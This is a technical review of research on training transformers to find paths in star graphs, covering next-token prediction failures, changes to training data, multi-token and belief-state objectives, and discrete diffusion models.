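Multi-token prediction has also helped with a different kind of path-finding, where the input contains no edges. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many paths through one fixed graph. At test time, the network receives only a start and a target and has to write a path from memory. Networks trained on next-token prediction tend to fail when they have to combine training paths. For example, a network trained on a path from A to B and another from B to C may not learn that A leads to C.

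Zhong and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that chooses the next node by adding two learned scores for each candidate. One score records whether the current node has an edge to the candidate, and the other records whether the candidate leads to the target. A separate set of weights, the transfer layer, turns the prediction for the next node into a prediction for the node after that.

Suppose a training path towards target t goes from i through a to b, and the transfer layer has learned that another node, c, also has an edge to b. If the network gives b too low a probability as the second node, the loss raises the scores of all nodes that lead to b, including c. The network learns that c leads to t, which is true even though no training path to t passed through c. But the same update strengthens the link from i to c, and the graph may have no such edge.

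In a test with the correct edges built into the transfer layer, the second-token loss helped the model learn correct connections much more than it led the model to learn false edges. Correct connections to a target had an average weight of 0.63 if they appeared in training paths and 0.34 if only the second-token loss could teach them. Real direct edges had an average weight of 1.90, compared with 0.16 for the false edges that the second-token loss could suggest.

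On random graphs with 100 nodes, two-token prediction helped modestly. With separate outputs like those Huang and colleagues use, it raised accuracy from 63.8 to 66.4 percent on problems that required combining paths, and from 30.8 to 36.1 percent on the hardest ones. On problems close to the training paths, it was slightly worse than next-token prediction.

It was also worse on Blocksworld, a standard planning task about stacking blocks, at all five training set sizes. With the largest set, it scored 76.3 percent, against 77.9 for next-token prediction. A version with a six-layer transfer layer that also received the correct next node scored 85.7 percent. Predicting a second token therefore doesn't help planning in every design, and how the network produces that prediction can matter more than whether it makes one.

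In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found false links in a linear model trained on just two paths, A C E and B D E. Two-token prediction strengthened a step from A to D, which neither path contains, because both C and D lead to E. A shuffled star graph is new in every problem, so a network can't store such links between particular nodes, and this side effect matters mainly for memorised graphs.

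### Learning to search step by step

A network can also learn graph search through next-token training if the training text contains the steps of the search. Ma and Sojoudi prove this for their two-layer depth-first search network, which outputs every move and is trained with ordinary next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

All the training examples share one graph shape with different node names. A chain of three edges leads to a hub with K dead-end neighbours. The written search visits each neighbour in turn, returning to the hub each time, then goes back along the chain. The target has no edges, so the search never reaches it and has to explore every other node.

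Training adjusts how strongly the two attention heads in layer 2, one for moving forward and one for backtracking, respond to the current node. Because every node name is equally common in every role, the four trainable matrices reduce to eight numbers, and Ma and Sojoudi can track exactly how these change. Over training time t, the forward signal grows like 2 log t and the backtracking signal like log t, so the forward signal comes to dominate, as depth-first search requires.

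The resulting rule works on any directed graph with the same number of nodes, N. Ma and Sojoudi measure the worst loss over all such graphs and all valid searches, counting every permitted move as correct. They prove that this loss falls at least as fast as a constant times t^(−(N−1)/N), which is close to 1/t when N is large.

In a test on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs, the network learned to choose correctly in most kinds of state very early in training. It took about 500 times as long to learn the last kind, in which the current node also had an edge back to the node the search had come from.

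The theorem has strong assumptions. The initial weights must be small and slightly favour matches between identical nodes. If all the weights start equal, the backtracking head may never become active. Ma and Sojoudi also don't train layer 1, but set it by hand to copy the preceding token.

Huang and colleagues say next-token training fails to build that fixed layer, so the two theorems don't conflict. In both, next-token training learns layer 2 once layer 1 joins the ends of each edge.

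The tasks differ more than the training methods do. In depth-first search, the next move depends only on the current node, its edges and the moves already written. The target's position doesn't affect the next move until the search reaches the target. Each prediction therefore needs a single round of lookups, and teacher forcing supplies the earlier moves. On a star graph problem, the network must give the result of the search in its first new token, before it has written any of the moves leading to that result.

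## Next-token training that succeeds when the data are changed

Next-token training can teach a forward-only transformer to find the first step before it writes anything, if researchers change the training data. Most of the evidence comes from two papers by Frydenlund, which together provide the main argument that next-token prediction itself does not cause the failure. The first varies how the graph is written, and the second mainly varies which problems the network trains on.

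### Writing the same graph differently

In the 2024 paper, Frydenlund trained six-layer networks on two million problems with five-node arms. Each setting had 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five, with a different random seed for each run. A run counted as a success if the network answered at least 95 percent of new problems correctly.

The first change was to shuffle whole arms instead of single edges. The running example might then read 7 8, 8 2, 2 6, 6 5, 7 3, 3 9, 9 1, 1 4. This makes the task much easier, because the network can find the first step by counting positions. Success on this version is therefore weak evidence that the network can search.

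Even so, forward-only networks solved it reliably only when the question came before the graph. With the question last, 17 of 44 runs succeeded, and with the question first, all 44 did. This difference comes entirely from how the problem was written. When the edges were shuffled individually, however, all 44 runs failed even with the question first.

Frydenlund also noticed that many failed runs were overfitting. To prevent this, Frydenlund repeated each graph in the same batch, changing only the goal. The running example would appear once with goal 4 and once with goal 5, for which the answer is 7 8 2 6 5.

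| Network and edge order | Extra goals per graph | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only, arms shuffled, question last | 0 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward-only, arms shuffled, question last | 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Forward-only, arms shuffled, question first | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Forward-only, edges shuffled, question first | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder, edges shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
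| Encoder-decoder, edges shuffled | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only, edges shuffled | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only, edges shuffled | 1 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger encoder-only, edges shuffled | 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The table gives the number of successful runs out of 11. It leaves out a related setting, in which two of the 11 runs with the smaller encoder-only network are missing. With shuffled edges and at least three arms, the extra goals stopped forward-only networks from overfitting, but they still chose the first step at random. Overfitting is therefore a separate problem from the failure to find the solution.

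The other rows concern networks that read the graph without a causal mask. An encoder-decoder network has one part that reads the whole question without a mask and another that writes the answer from left to right. Frydenlund trained one with ordinary teacher forcing, so the edge-following shortcut was available throughout. It rarely succeeded, but its four successes are the first evidence in this line of work that the original task can be learned with teacher forcing.

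An encoder-only network has no causal mask and learns by filling in randomly hidden answer tokens. Its larger version succeeded in 43 of 44 runs. Removing the mask can't fully explain this, because a network with separate unmasked parts for the question and the answer had the same training objective but succeeded in only eight of 44 runs with one extra goal. Frydenlund suggests that the encoder-only network does better because information can flow from the answer positions back into the graph. For example, it might store the goal in the last answer position and use it while processing the edges.

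### Supervision adulteration

None of the forward-only networks in the 2024 paper learned the task with shuffled edges, but many in the 2025 paper did. Frydenlund trained a small network, with eight layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of length 64, on 100 million freshly generated problems. Each problem began with the question, and each graph used only as many names as it had nodes. Every setting had five runs, apart from a few that stopped early because of hardware problems. The graphs had two to five arms of five, seven, nine, 12 or 15 nodes, and Frydenlund tested longer arms only while a method still looked promising.

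Without further changes, all 40 runs on five-node and seven-node arms failed. Nobody can tune the learning rate or other settings on a task that no network learns, so Frydenlund tuned them on an easier version in which the edges of each arm keep their order, then used the same settings everywhere.

Frydenlund attributes the failure to "supervision adulteration", meaning that training gives the network too much help of the wrong kind through the target tokens, the correct earlier tokens and the edge list. The network can take a shortcut by following the edge that leaves the previous token. If either that token or that edge were missing, it would have to trace the path back from the goal.

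This explanation is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, but it suggests a different remedy. They tried to disable the shortcut by hiding the answer. Frydenlund argues that a network needs practice on smaller versions of the first-step problem, and that it can learn from them even if the shortcut is still available. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition.

### Smaller versions of the task

The most direct way to create smaller versions is to change the goal in the question. Frydenlund sampled the goal from all the nodes after the start on the correct arm, but still required the whole arm as the answer. In the running example, the first step is always 3. If the goal is 3, the network can copy it. If the goal is 9, the network needs one backward lookup. Goal 1 takes two lookups and goal 4 takes three, so the network can learn the search one lookup at a time. At test time, the goal is always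 the last node. The shortcut still works for every answer token after the first, as in the original task.

Mixing arm lengths in the training data has the same effect. On the arm 7 3 9, the first step is one lookup from the goal, and each extra node adds another lookup. Frydenlund also varied the number of arms while keeping each arm at five nodes. All 15 of those runs failed, which suggests that networks need shorter searches, not just more varied graphs.

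Hiding some of the answer tokens creates easier problems within a single answer. If the input is 7 followed by a dummy token, node 3 is hidden, so the network can't follow an edge from it and has to predict 9 by stepping back twice from the goal. If the input is 7 3 followed by a dummy token, the network might predict 1 by following two edges forwards. It is unclear how much practice on this second kind of problem helps with the first step. Unlike teacherless training, the method keeps the shortcut available wherever the previous token is visible. In some runs, Frydenlund replaced answer tokens with random nodes instead of dummies, so that following an edge from one of them would usually give a wrong prediction.

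Another method trains the network mostly on trees and tests it on star graphs. Suppose the correct arm of the running example forks at node 3, with edges 7 3, 3 9, 3 1 and 1 4. The network must write the side branch before the branch with the goal, which again gives 7 3 9 1 4. After 7 3, it has to choose between 9 and 1, which is a small two-arm problem inside the larger one. One step back from the goal, 4, reaches 1, so 9 must be on the side branch and comes first.

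The fork also makes node 3 easier to find, since it is now only two steps back from the goal. After 9, the shortcut fails because no edge joins 9 to 1, but it works again for the last node. Frydenlund calls these graphs split trees. One in ten training examples was still an ordinary star graph, so the networks did not have to transfer to a shape they had never seen.

The next table gives the percentage of successful runs for 2, 3, 4 and 5 arms, in that order and separated by slashes. A dash means Frydenlund reports no result.

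| Change to the training data | 5-node arms | 7-node arms | 9-node arms | 12-node arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Goals sampled along the arm | 100 / 100 / 80 / 40 | 100 / 80 / 20 / 40 | – | – |
| Arm lengths from 2 up to the length shown | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / – / – / – |
| Mixed lengths and sampled goals | – | – | 60 / 0 / 20 / 80 | – / 20 / – / – |
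| Stretches of the answer hidden | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 80 / 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / – / – / – |
| Stretches of the answer hidden or replaced | 80 / 80 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 80 / – / – | 20 / 0 / – / – |
| Split trees | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 / 20 / 60 | 80 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Edges of each arm kept in order | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / – / – | 0 / 0 / – / – |

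The runs with mixed lengths are a little easier than the others because the test graphs have mixed lengths too. Frydenlund also expects sampled goals and mixed lengths to need more examples than the other methods, because these two add only one search problem per example, whereas a split tree or a partly hidden answer can contain several.

Training was less successful with another kind of tree, in which a node could have several side branches. The network was trained to divide its probability evenly between the nodes it was allowed to write next. Only nine of 40 runs succeeded, although most did better than chance. Frydenlund suspects that these targets trained the network to guess evenly between neighbours, which failing networks already do at the start node.

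The success with sampled goals also counts against Frydenlund's earlier idea that the task is hard because the answer depends on a single token. If that were the cause, naming several nodes of the arm in the question should help more than naming one, but it helped less. When the question named several nodes on seven-node arms, 60 percent of runs succeeded on graphs with two arms, and none succeeded on graphs with more arms. Frydenlund thinks the extra nodes may have added too much noise for a clear test.

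### Keeping the edges in order

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by decomposition. Here, Frydenlund mixed the edges of different arms but kept each arm's own edges in order. The running example might read 7 8, 7 3, 3 9, 8 2, 9 1, 2 6, 1 4, 6 5. Most runs on five-node arms succeeded, even though the shortcut remained available and the first step still took three backward lookups, because every training problem has a full-length arm with its last node as the goal. Networks that solved this version still used the shortcut for the later nodes.

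Frydenlund concludes that the causal mask accounts for some of the difficulty. If the edges keep their order, a network that joins them inside the list needs one rule instead of two.

Another possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that the order gives the network a clue it can use before it has learned to follow an arm. With two arms of five nodes, the arm whose first edge comes earlier in the list is also the first to finish in 57 percent of all possible orders. The figure is 66 percent if each new edge comes from an arm picked at random, until one runs out. A network can therefore beat chance by comparing positions, so partial progress lowers the loss, which it does not do in the original task. The experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of the mask.

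Either way, the result contradicts the paper's claim that decomposition is necessary, though the evidence supports the weaker claim that it is often enough. The two kinds of change also seem to address different difficulties, because they work better together. On graphs with five arms of nine nodes, hiding stretches of the answer alone failed in all five runs, but three of five runs succeeded when the edges also kept their order.

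### Is it the choice or the path that is hard?

A scratchpad is text that a network writes before its answer, usually to record intermediate steps. Frydenlund used scratchpads to test which part of the task causes the difficulty.

One scratchpad lists the first and last node of every arm. Sorted by first node, the running example gives 3 4 8 5, since the arm that begins with 3 ends at 4 and the arm that begins with 8 ends at 5. The answer is then easy to find, because the network can look up which first node is paired with the goal. Frydenlund tried four versions, varying which node came first in each pair and which node the pairs were sorted by. Only four of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms of five nodes.

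The failed networks could write part of the scratchpad. They learned to identify and sort the first nodes, which are next to the start, and the last nodes, which appear only once in the edge list. But they couldn't match each first node to the last node on the same arm. With four arms, they got the first match right a quarter of the time, the second a third of the time and the third half the time, as they would by guessing among the remaining nodes.

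After the network has written 3, it only has to follow the path from 3 to 9 to 1 to 4 and write the last node, without choosing an arm. Frydenlund concludes that rebuilding the arm, "not planning", makes the task hard.

The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. In the original task, the goal also determines the first step completely, so a solver that has traced the arm has no choice left to make. Matching 3 with 4 requires the same information about the graph as choosing 3 because the goal is 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task to require several hidden steps before the first output, and the scratchpad requires them too. Whether those steps count as planning depends partly on how the word is defined. The new finding is that networks fail at them even when the task doesn't present them as a decision.

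With four arms, the scratchpad also gives the network three difficult tokens to learn from, because three of the matches require tracing a whole arm. These three hard predictions were no more useful than one. This fits the decomposition account, in which the network needs easier predictions rather than just more hard ones.

Two other scratchpads did include easier predictions, and they worked much better. In one, the network listed the nodes of the correct arm in any order before writing the answer. In the other, it listed them in numerical order, which gives 1 3 4 7 9 for the running example. Some of these nodes are closer to the goal than others, so the network could learn to find them gradually. With both methods, all runs on five-node arms succeeded. On graphs with two, three, four and five nine-node arms, the success rates were 100, 40, 0 and 0 percent for any order and 100, 100, 0 and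 20 percent for numerical order.

A network that may list the nodes in any order could write the arm backwards, using one lookup per token, and so solve every graph, as the networks trained on reversed answers did. Frydenlund's networks never learned this order on their own, so the solution was easy to learn only when the training data demonstrated it.

### The dispute over subgoals

Hu and colleagues had already tried replacing the goal with an intermediate node on the path. A forward-only network trained on the altered data performed poorly on G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(2, 20). They got similar results with fill-in-the-middle training, which moves a stretch from the middle of a sequence to its end. They suspect that easy shortcuts leave the network with gradients too weak to develop a useful representation.

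To explain the conflict, Frydenlund repeated the sampled-goal experiment under conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed training set of one million problems, 100 possible names and the question after the graph. Three of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under Frydenlund's own conditions. With a 15 percent success rate, three runs would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

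The two sets of results are compatible in terms of graph size. Under the older conditions, Frydenlund had one success in five runs on G(2, 5) and none on G(5, 5), and no experiment with sampled goals used arms close to 20 nodes long. The reason for the difference is less clear. Frydenlund stresses the importance of fresh data, but Hu and colleagues generated new graphs for every batch and still failed. However, they put the question last and used 50 names. Frydenlund changed the data, the names and the position of the question together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters most.

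The 16 successful runs weaken Hu and colleagues' explanation. In all of them, the shortcut was as easy to learn as before and applied to just as many tokens, so an available shortcut can't by itself prevent a network from learning the search.

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence. It kept Bachmann and Nagarajan's data format and 200,000 training problems, but in half of the training sequences it inserted a later piece of the path before the first step. For example, the answer 7 3 9 1 4 might become 7, an opening marker, 9 1, a closing marker and then 3 9 1 4. The inserted piece never included the first step or the goal. Within that piece, the network needs one lookup back from the goal to write 1 and two to write 9, so the method also creates smaller versions of the task.

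They used it to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model, with ordinary teacher forcing. The model then solved new G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(20, 5) problems perfectly, without first writing an inserted piece. Standard training on the same problems gave accuracies of 50, 20 and 5 percent respectively. On G(2, 10), the model stayed near 50 percent when it answered directly. Accuracy rose to 91 percent when it first wrote a piece of the path, provided that training had varied which piece it saw.

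A larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved G(2, 5) and G(5, 5) with standard training on unchanged data, but stayed at chance on G(20, 5) and G(2, 10). This is further evidence that changing the data isn't always necessary. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for such an exception in pretrained models. Thankaraj and colleagues report the best result from several learning rates but not how often training succeeded, so their perfect scores don't show how reliable either approach is.

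### Longer arms and the original claim

None of Frydenlund's changes to the data scales well. Many methods are reliable on five-node arms, but on 12-node arms the best result without a scratchpad is one success in five runs. Lack of depth may explain part of the decline. Eight layers are just enough to step back one edge at a time along a nine-node arm, so a longer arm requires a more efficient algorithm, such as doubling. But success rates also fall at seven nodes, where depth is sufficient, and they often fall as the number of arms grows, which doesn't affect the depth required.

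With two arms of 12 nodes and the edges kept in order, no run reached 95 percent accuracy, but four of five did clearly better than chance. Frydenlund expects that longer training would have made such runs succeed. The number of examples a run needed varied greatly with the random seed. Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues independently found similar limits on more general graphs.

Frydenlund also leaves open why networks need smaller versions of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument offers a partial answer. If each lookup has ten candidate routines, finding three lookups one at a time means trying 30 routines instead of 1,000 combinations. This explains why a series of easier problems would help on long arms, but not why a network trained on 100 million examples can't find three lookups without such a series.

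Frydenlund calls the original claim against next-token prediction, and its proposed extension to harder planning tasks, "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". This is fair for the broad version of the claim. The same kind of network, trained with the same objective and tested on the same kind of graph, can learn the task, so next-token prediction does not rule it out. The network can learn the task even when nothing prevents it from learning the shortcut.

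Bachmann and Nagarajan also claimed, more narrowly, that teacher forcing on the original problems removes the signal a network needs. Frydenlund's experiments mostly support this. All 40 baseline runs on the unchanged task failed, even with fresh data, few names and the question first. Most of the successful changes work by restoring easier search problems of the kind that teacher forcing had made unnecessary. They also make the training problems different from the test problems, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim was about networks trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

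How much the narrower claim matters in practice depends on how often real training data resemble the original star graph. A designer who knows that the search is hard can add shorter arms or intermediate goals. But a network trained on ordinary text can learn from easier versions of a problem only if the text happens to contain them.

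## Models trained to predict more than the next token

Changing the training objective can also give a network easier search problems, without editing the data. Hu and colleagues designed the Belief State Transformer for this purpose. It learns to extend a sequence forwards from its beginning and backwards from its end. Later researchers have looked for objectives that have the same effect but need less compute.

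### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders, each a stack of transformer layers. The forward encoder F reads a prefix, which is the first t tokens of a sequence, and produces a vector. The backward encoder B reads a suffix, which runs from some later token to the end, and produces another. Two output heads then use both vectors. The next-token head Tₙ predicts the token right after the prefix, and the previous-token head Tₚ predicts the token right before the suffix. For a sequence of T tokens, training minimises the average of

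$$-\log T_n\big(x_{t+1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),B(x_{t+k:T})\big)-\log T_p\big(x_{t+k-1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),B(x_{t+k:T})\big)$$

over all pairs of a prefix and a suffix with at least one token between them. There are about T²/2 such pairs, whereas ordinary training makes only T predictions. Each encoder still processes the sequence just once, because the program can store the vectors and combine them in pairs at the output heads.

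In the running example, the answer is 7 3 9 1 4. When the prefix ends at the start, node 7, the model has to make these predictions:

| Suffix | Next token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 1 4 | 3 | 3 |

Only the forward encoder receives the graph, and it does not receive the suffix. The forward vector at node 7 is therefore the same in all four rows, and it has to contain enough information about the graph for every prediction. The edge-following shortcut doesn't give 9 or 1, because the prefix stops before the nodes that lead to them. The network could trace the arm back from the goal, reaching 1, 9 and 3 after one, two and three lookups, and store these nodes in the vector. Or it could store many of the edges, and the heads could then find the edge that leads to the first node of the suffix.

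There is no suffix during generation, so Hu and colleagues compute the backward encoder's output for an empty suffix once and reuse it at every step. They can then discard the backward encoder, which leaves a forward-only transformer that generates one token at a time.

### Star graph results and training cost

Hu and colleagues trained separate models on G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(2, 20) and tested each on 10,000 new graphs. Their appendix lists 8 million training examples for each size and 100 passes through them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which has several of the same authors, instead describes these experiments as using new graphs for every batch. Either way, the models trained on far more graphs than the 200,000 that Bachmann and Nagarajan used.

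The Belief State Transformer solved all three sizes. None of the baselines solved more than G(2, 5), although they had the same data and at least as much computation.

The result for G(2, 20) also makes it almost certain that the forward-only baseline failed because training did not find suitable weights, rather than because it could not represent a solution. Without its backward encoder, the trained network is a forward-only transformer with the same number of layers and the same width as the baseline. Each encoder has six layers, while stepping back along a 20-node arm takes 19 layers and working from both ends takes 11, so the trained network must use a method that needs fewer layers, such as doubling. It may also benefit from its width, since its vectors have 768 entries and the edge list contains only 76 node tokens.

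Accuracy fell to the level of guessing when Hu and colleagues removed either the previous-token head or the backward encoder. The first result is surprising because the next-token head still had a series of easier problems to learn from. With the suffix 9 1 4, the first step is one lookup away, and with 1 4 it is two. These problems resemble the intermediate goals that worked in Frydenlund's experiments but failed in Hu and colleagues' own. Under Hu and colleagues' conditions, practice at predicting the first step from nearer goals was not enough, and the network also had to predict the other nodes from the same vector.

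The "Belief State Transformer" paper attributes the model's success to the previous-token loss, which it says keeps the task from collapsing into the parity problem. To check what the model had learned, the researchers trained small networks to read the answer from its first hidden state on G(2, 5). These networks could recover every later node from the Belief State Transformer but not from the forward-only transformer. Nodes near the end of the arm became readable earlier in training than nodes near the start, as one would expect if the model learned the backward search one lookup at a time. But the hidden state also contained more of the graph description, so the test doesn't show whether the model had traced the arm or mainly stored edges.

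The method is expensive. Hu and colleagues measured the cost on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories:

| | Ordinary GPT | Original Belief State Transformer | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters during training | 57 million | 114 million | 57 million |
| Training iterations per second | 3.09 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Next-token loss | 0.929 | 1.013 | 0.926 |

The original version trains about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer and is worse at predicting the next token. The improved version uses one set of weights for both encoders, samples 2 percent of the prefix–suffix pairs and adds an ordinary next-token head, which receives most of the weight in the loss. It still trains almost four times more slowly than GPT. The star graph results come from the original version, so they don't show that the improved version can find the first step.

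### What the hidden state has to contain

Hu and colleagues prove that the forward vector of an ideal Belief State Transformer, one whose two heads always give the true probabilities, is a belief state, so one can sample the rest of the sequence from it. The proof writes the probability of the remaining tokens from back to front:

$$P(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})=P(x_T\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{T-1}\mid x_{1:t},x_T)\cdots P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},x_{t+2:T})$$

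The previous-token head gives every factor on the right. With an empty suffix, it gives the probabilities for the last token. After drawing that token, we encode it as the suffix and draw the token before it, and so on back to the prefix. The forward vector is the only source of information about the prefix, so it must contain everything about the prefix that matters for the future tokens. In the running example, sampling starts from the vector at node 7 and produces 4, 1, 9 and 3.

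Next-token prediction does not guarantee that the vector for a prefix contains all the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. In a language that consists only of ACA and BCB, a perfect next-token predictor can give A and B the same vector, because it can attend to the first letter again when it predicts the last. The Belief State Transformer has to predict the last letter from the first letter's vector and an empty suffix, so giving A and B the same vector would raise its loss.

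Predicting several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either. Consider the four equally likely sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where the two letters after D match and the two after S differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts the two letters separately can therefore give D and S the same vector without any extra loss, but that vector doesn't show whether the letters match.

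Zhong and colleagues argue that multi-token prediction nevertheless draws the vectors of different histories together when those histories have the same future. Their analysis, which approximates training near a given set of weights, is consistent with the example because it concerns merging histories with the same future, whereas a belief state requires separating histories with different futures.

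These theorems concern what the hidden state encodes after training, the third meaning of "representation" from the start of this report. They don't show that a forward-only transformer cannot compute the first step. An ideal next-token predictor would write node 3 after node 7 whether or not its hidden state also encoded nodes 9 and 1. The networks that fail on the star graph are not ideal predictors, and a belief-state objective helps them by rewarding them for finding these later nodes, which makes it a remedy for an optimisation failure.

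The gap between separate and joint prediction doesn't arise on a star graph either, because each question has only one correct answer. If separate heads predict every remaining node perfectly from the vector at node 7, that vector determines the whole answer and is a belief state. Any difference between the two objectives on star graphs must therefore come from how easily networks learn under them.

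### Other ways to train the first step

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual form of multi-token prediction, in which a separate head predicts each future token from the same hidden state. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) replaces these heads with a module that predicts the tokens together. At node 7, the module predicts 9 after receiving 3, then 1 after receiving 3 and 9, then 4. This is teacher forcing, but the module can attend only to the supplied nodes and the hidden state at node 7. It can't look up the edge between 3 and 9 in the graph, so the hidden state must already contain that information.

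Ahn and colleagues contrast this with the design of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model whose additional prediction layers can attend to the whole history. On a star graph, such a layer could follow the edge from node 3 once it received 3 as input, so the hidden state would need to hold less.

With a six-layer network and new graphs in every batch, joint prediction solved G(2, 5), G(2, 10) and G(5, 5), while separate heads solved only G(2, 5). Joint prediction also beat ordinary training when it predicted only one or two tokens beyond the next. On G(7, 7), which has 43 nodes, it did not reach full accuracy within 20,000 training steps.

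*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses hidden states as the targets. A small feed-forward network receives the current hidden state and the next token, and learns to predict the next hidden state. At node 7, it receives the hidden state and the next node, 3, and must predict the hidden state at node 3, from which the output head predicts 9. Since the small network has no access to the edges, the state at node 7 must again contain the information needed to continue the arm. Training doesn't adjust the target state to make it easier to predict, because otherwise the transformer could make all its hidden states alike.

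The paper proves that perfect next-token and next-state predictions make each hidden state a belief state. One can read a token from the current state, use it to compute the next state, and repeat to the end, so predicting one state ahead is enough in theory. On star graphs, however, the researchers trained the model to predict l − 2 states ahead, so that predictions made at the start could reach the goal.

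In the harder setting of 200,000 fixed problems and 100 node names, next-latent prediction solved nearly all test problems on G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7), while the Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on G(7, 7). The paper suggests that predicting hidden states avoids shortcuts better than predicting tokens. It also notes that hidden states give more training signal per example, which matters when data are scarce. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

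Register tokens add the extra training signal without passing it through the hidden state at node 7. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) insert a register token after each answer token during training and train it to predict a token several places ahead. A register after node 7 might have to predict node 1. It can attend to the question and to node 7, but not to later answer nodes or other registers, so it can't find node 1 by following an edge from node 9. Ordinary tokens can't attend to the registers, so the registers can be removed before generation.

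When Gerontopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large this way, it learned to solve star graphs of several sizes, although standard fine-tuning failed. The register and the ordinary token use the same layers, so learning to predict node 1 also trains the weights that have to predict node 3. The training doesn't require the hidden state at node 7 to contain the rest of the arm. The model can therefore learn the first step without a belief-state guarantee, which supports the view that the easier predictions matter more than where the network stores their results.

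Thankaraj and colleagues get a similar effect without changing the objective or the architecture, by inserting later nodes into the training answers.

Another option is to predict which tokens are coming without giving each one its own prediction. Frydenlund trained networks to rank the remaining nodes of the arm. After node 7, node 3 should have the highest score, followed by 9, 1 and 4. If σᵢ[j] is the score that the network gives to the j-th node of the arm when it has to predict the i-th, the loss is

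$$\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sum_{j=i}^{l}\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\max\big(0,\,1-(\sigma_i[j]-\sigma_i[k])\big).$$

A term is zero only if the earlier node scores at least one point higher than the later one. Additional terms, which proved crucial in early experiments, push the scores of all nodes in the correct arm above those of all other nodes. A network that scores 3 and 8 equally then incurs a loss, which it can reduce by first learning that 1 and 9 belong to the correct arm.

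Ranking worked better than two simpler targets, an unordered set of the remaining nodes and a fixed share of the probability for each node that shrank with distance. Frydenlund suspects that the shrinking shares failed because they gave distant nodes too little weight in the loss. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* also trains an extra output to rank future tokens by how soon they appear. This was the only method tested there that solved G(5, 5) perfectly. Separate prediction heads and DeepSeek's design failed on that graph, even with four heads.

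*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes a method by Mahajan and colleagues that compresses the future further. The model predicts a summary of the future tokens, which is either an unordered collection of them or a set of features learned by a model that reads in reverse. On a star graph, the unordered summary after node 7 would contain 3, 9, 1 and 4, similar to Frydenlund's simpler target. The summary learned in reverse is closer to the Belief State Transformer, but the main network predicts it instead of receiving it as input.

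### Diffusion models and the easy direction

A discrete diffusion model starts with an answer made up of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every position can attend to every other. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model with a forward-only transformer built on the same 12-layer design.

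The diffusion model learned the star graph from far fewer examples, and the gap grew with the size of the graph. This is because it usually filled in the answer from the goal back to the start. In the running example, it could write 1 next to the goal, then 9, then 3, with only one lookup for each. Nobody trained it to use this order, which Frydenlund's forward-only networks never learned to use in their scratchpads.

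Trainin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with two variants of the task. When both models had to write the answer from the goal to the start, they learned at nearly the same speed. When both had to give only the first step, the diffusion model learned about as slowly as the forward-only transformer. On the full task, the diffusion model can write down intermediate results in the convenient order, as a forward-only network does when it trains on reversed answers. Its success there is therefore not evidence that it is better at latent search, the search a network carries out before writing anything.

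In the same study, forward-only transformers trained with ordinary next-token prediction unexpectedly reached more than 95 percent accuracy on most of the graph sizes tested. They trained on up to 50 million new graphs, with no change to the order or content of the data. Trainin and colleagues included the edge list in the loss as well as the answer. When they trained only on the answer, with the same number of examples, the networks failed. Even with the edge list in the loss, the networks did not solve G(2, 10).

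They leave the reason open. The edge list is largely unpredictable because its names are random, but the end of the list can be predicted. After the first seven edges of the running example, the arm 7 3 9 1 4 is complete and the remaining pieces are 7 8 and 2 6 5, so the last edge must be 8 2. Predicting it requires a network to join edges into longer pieces, which could help it learn to find the first step.

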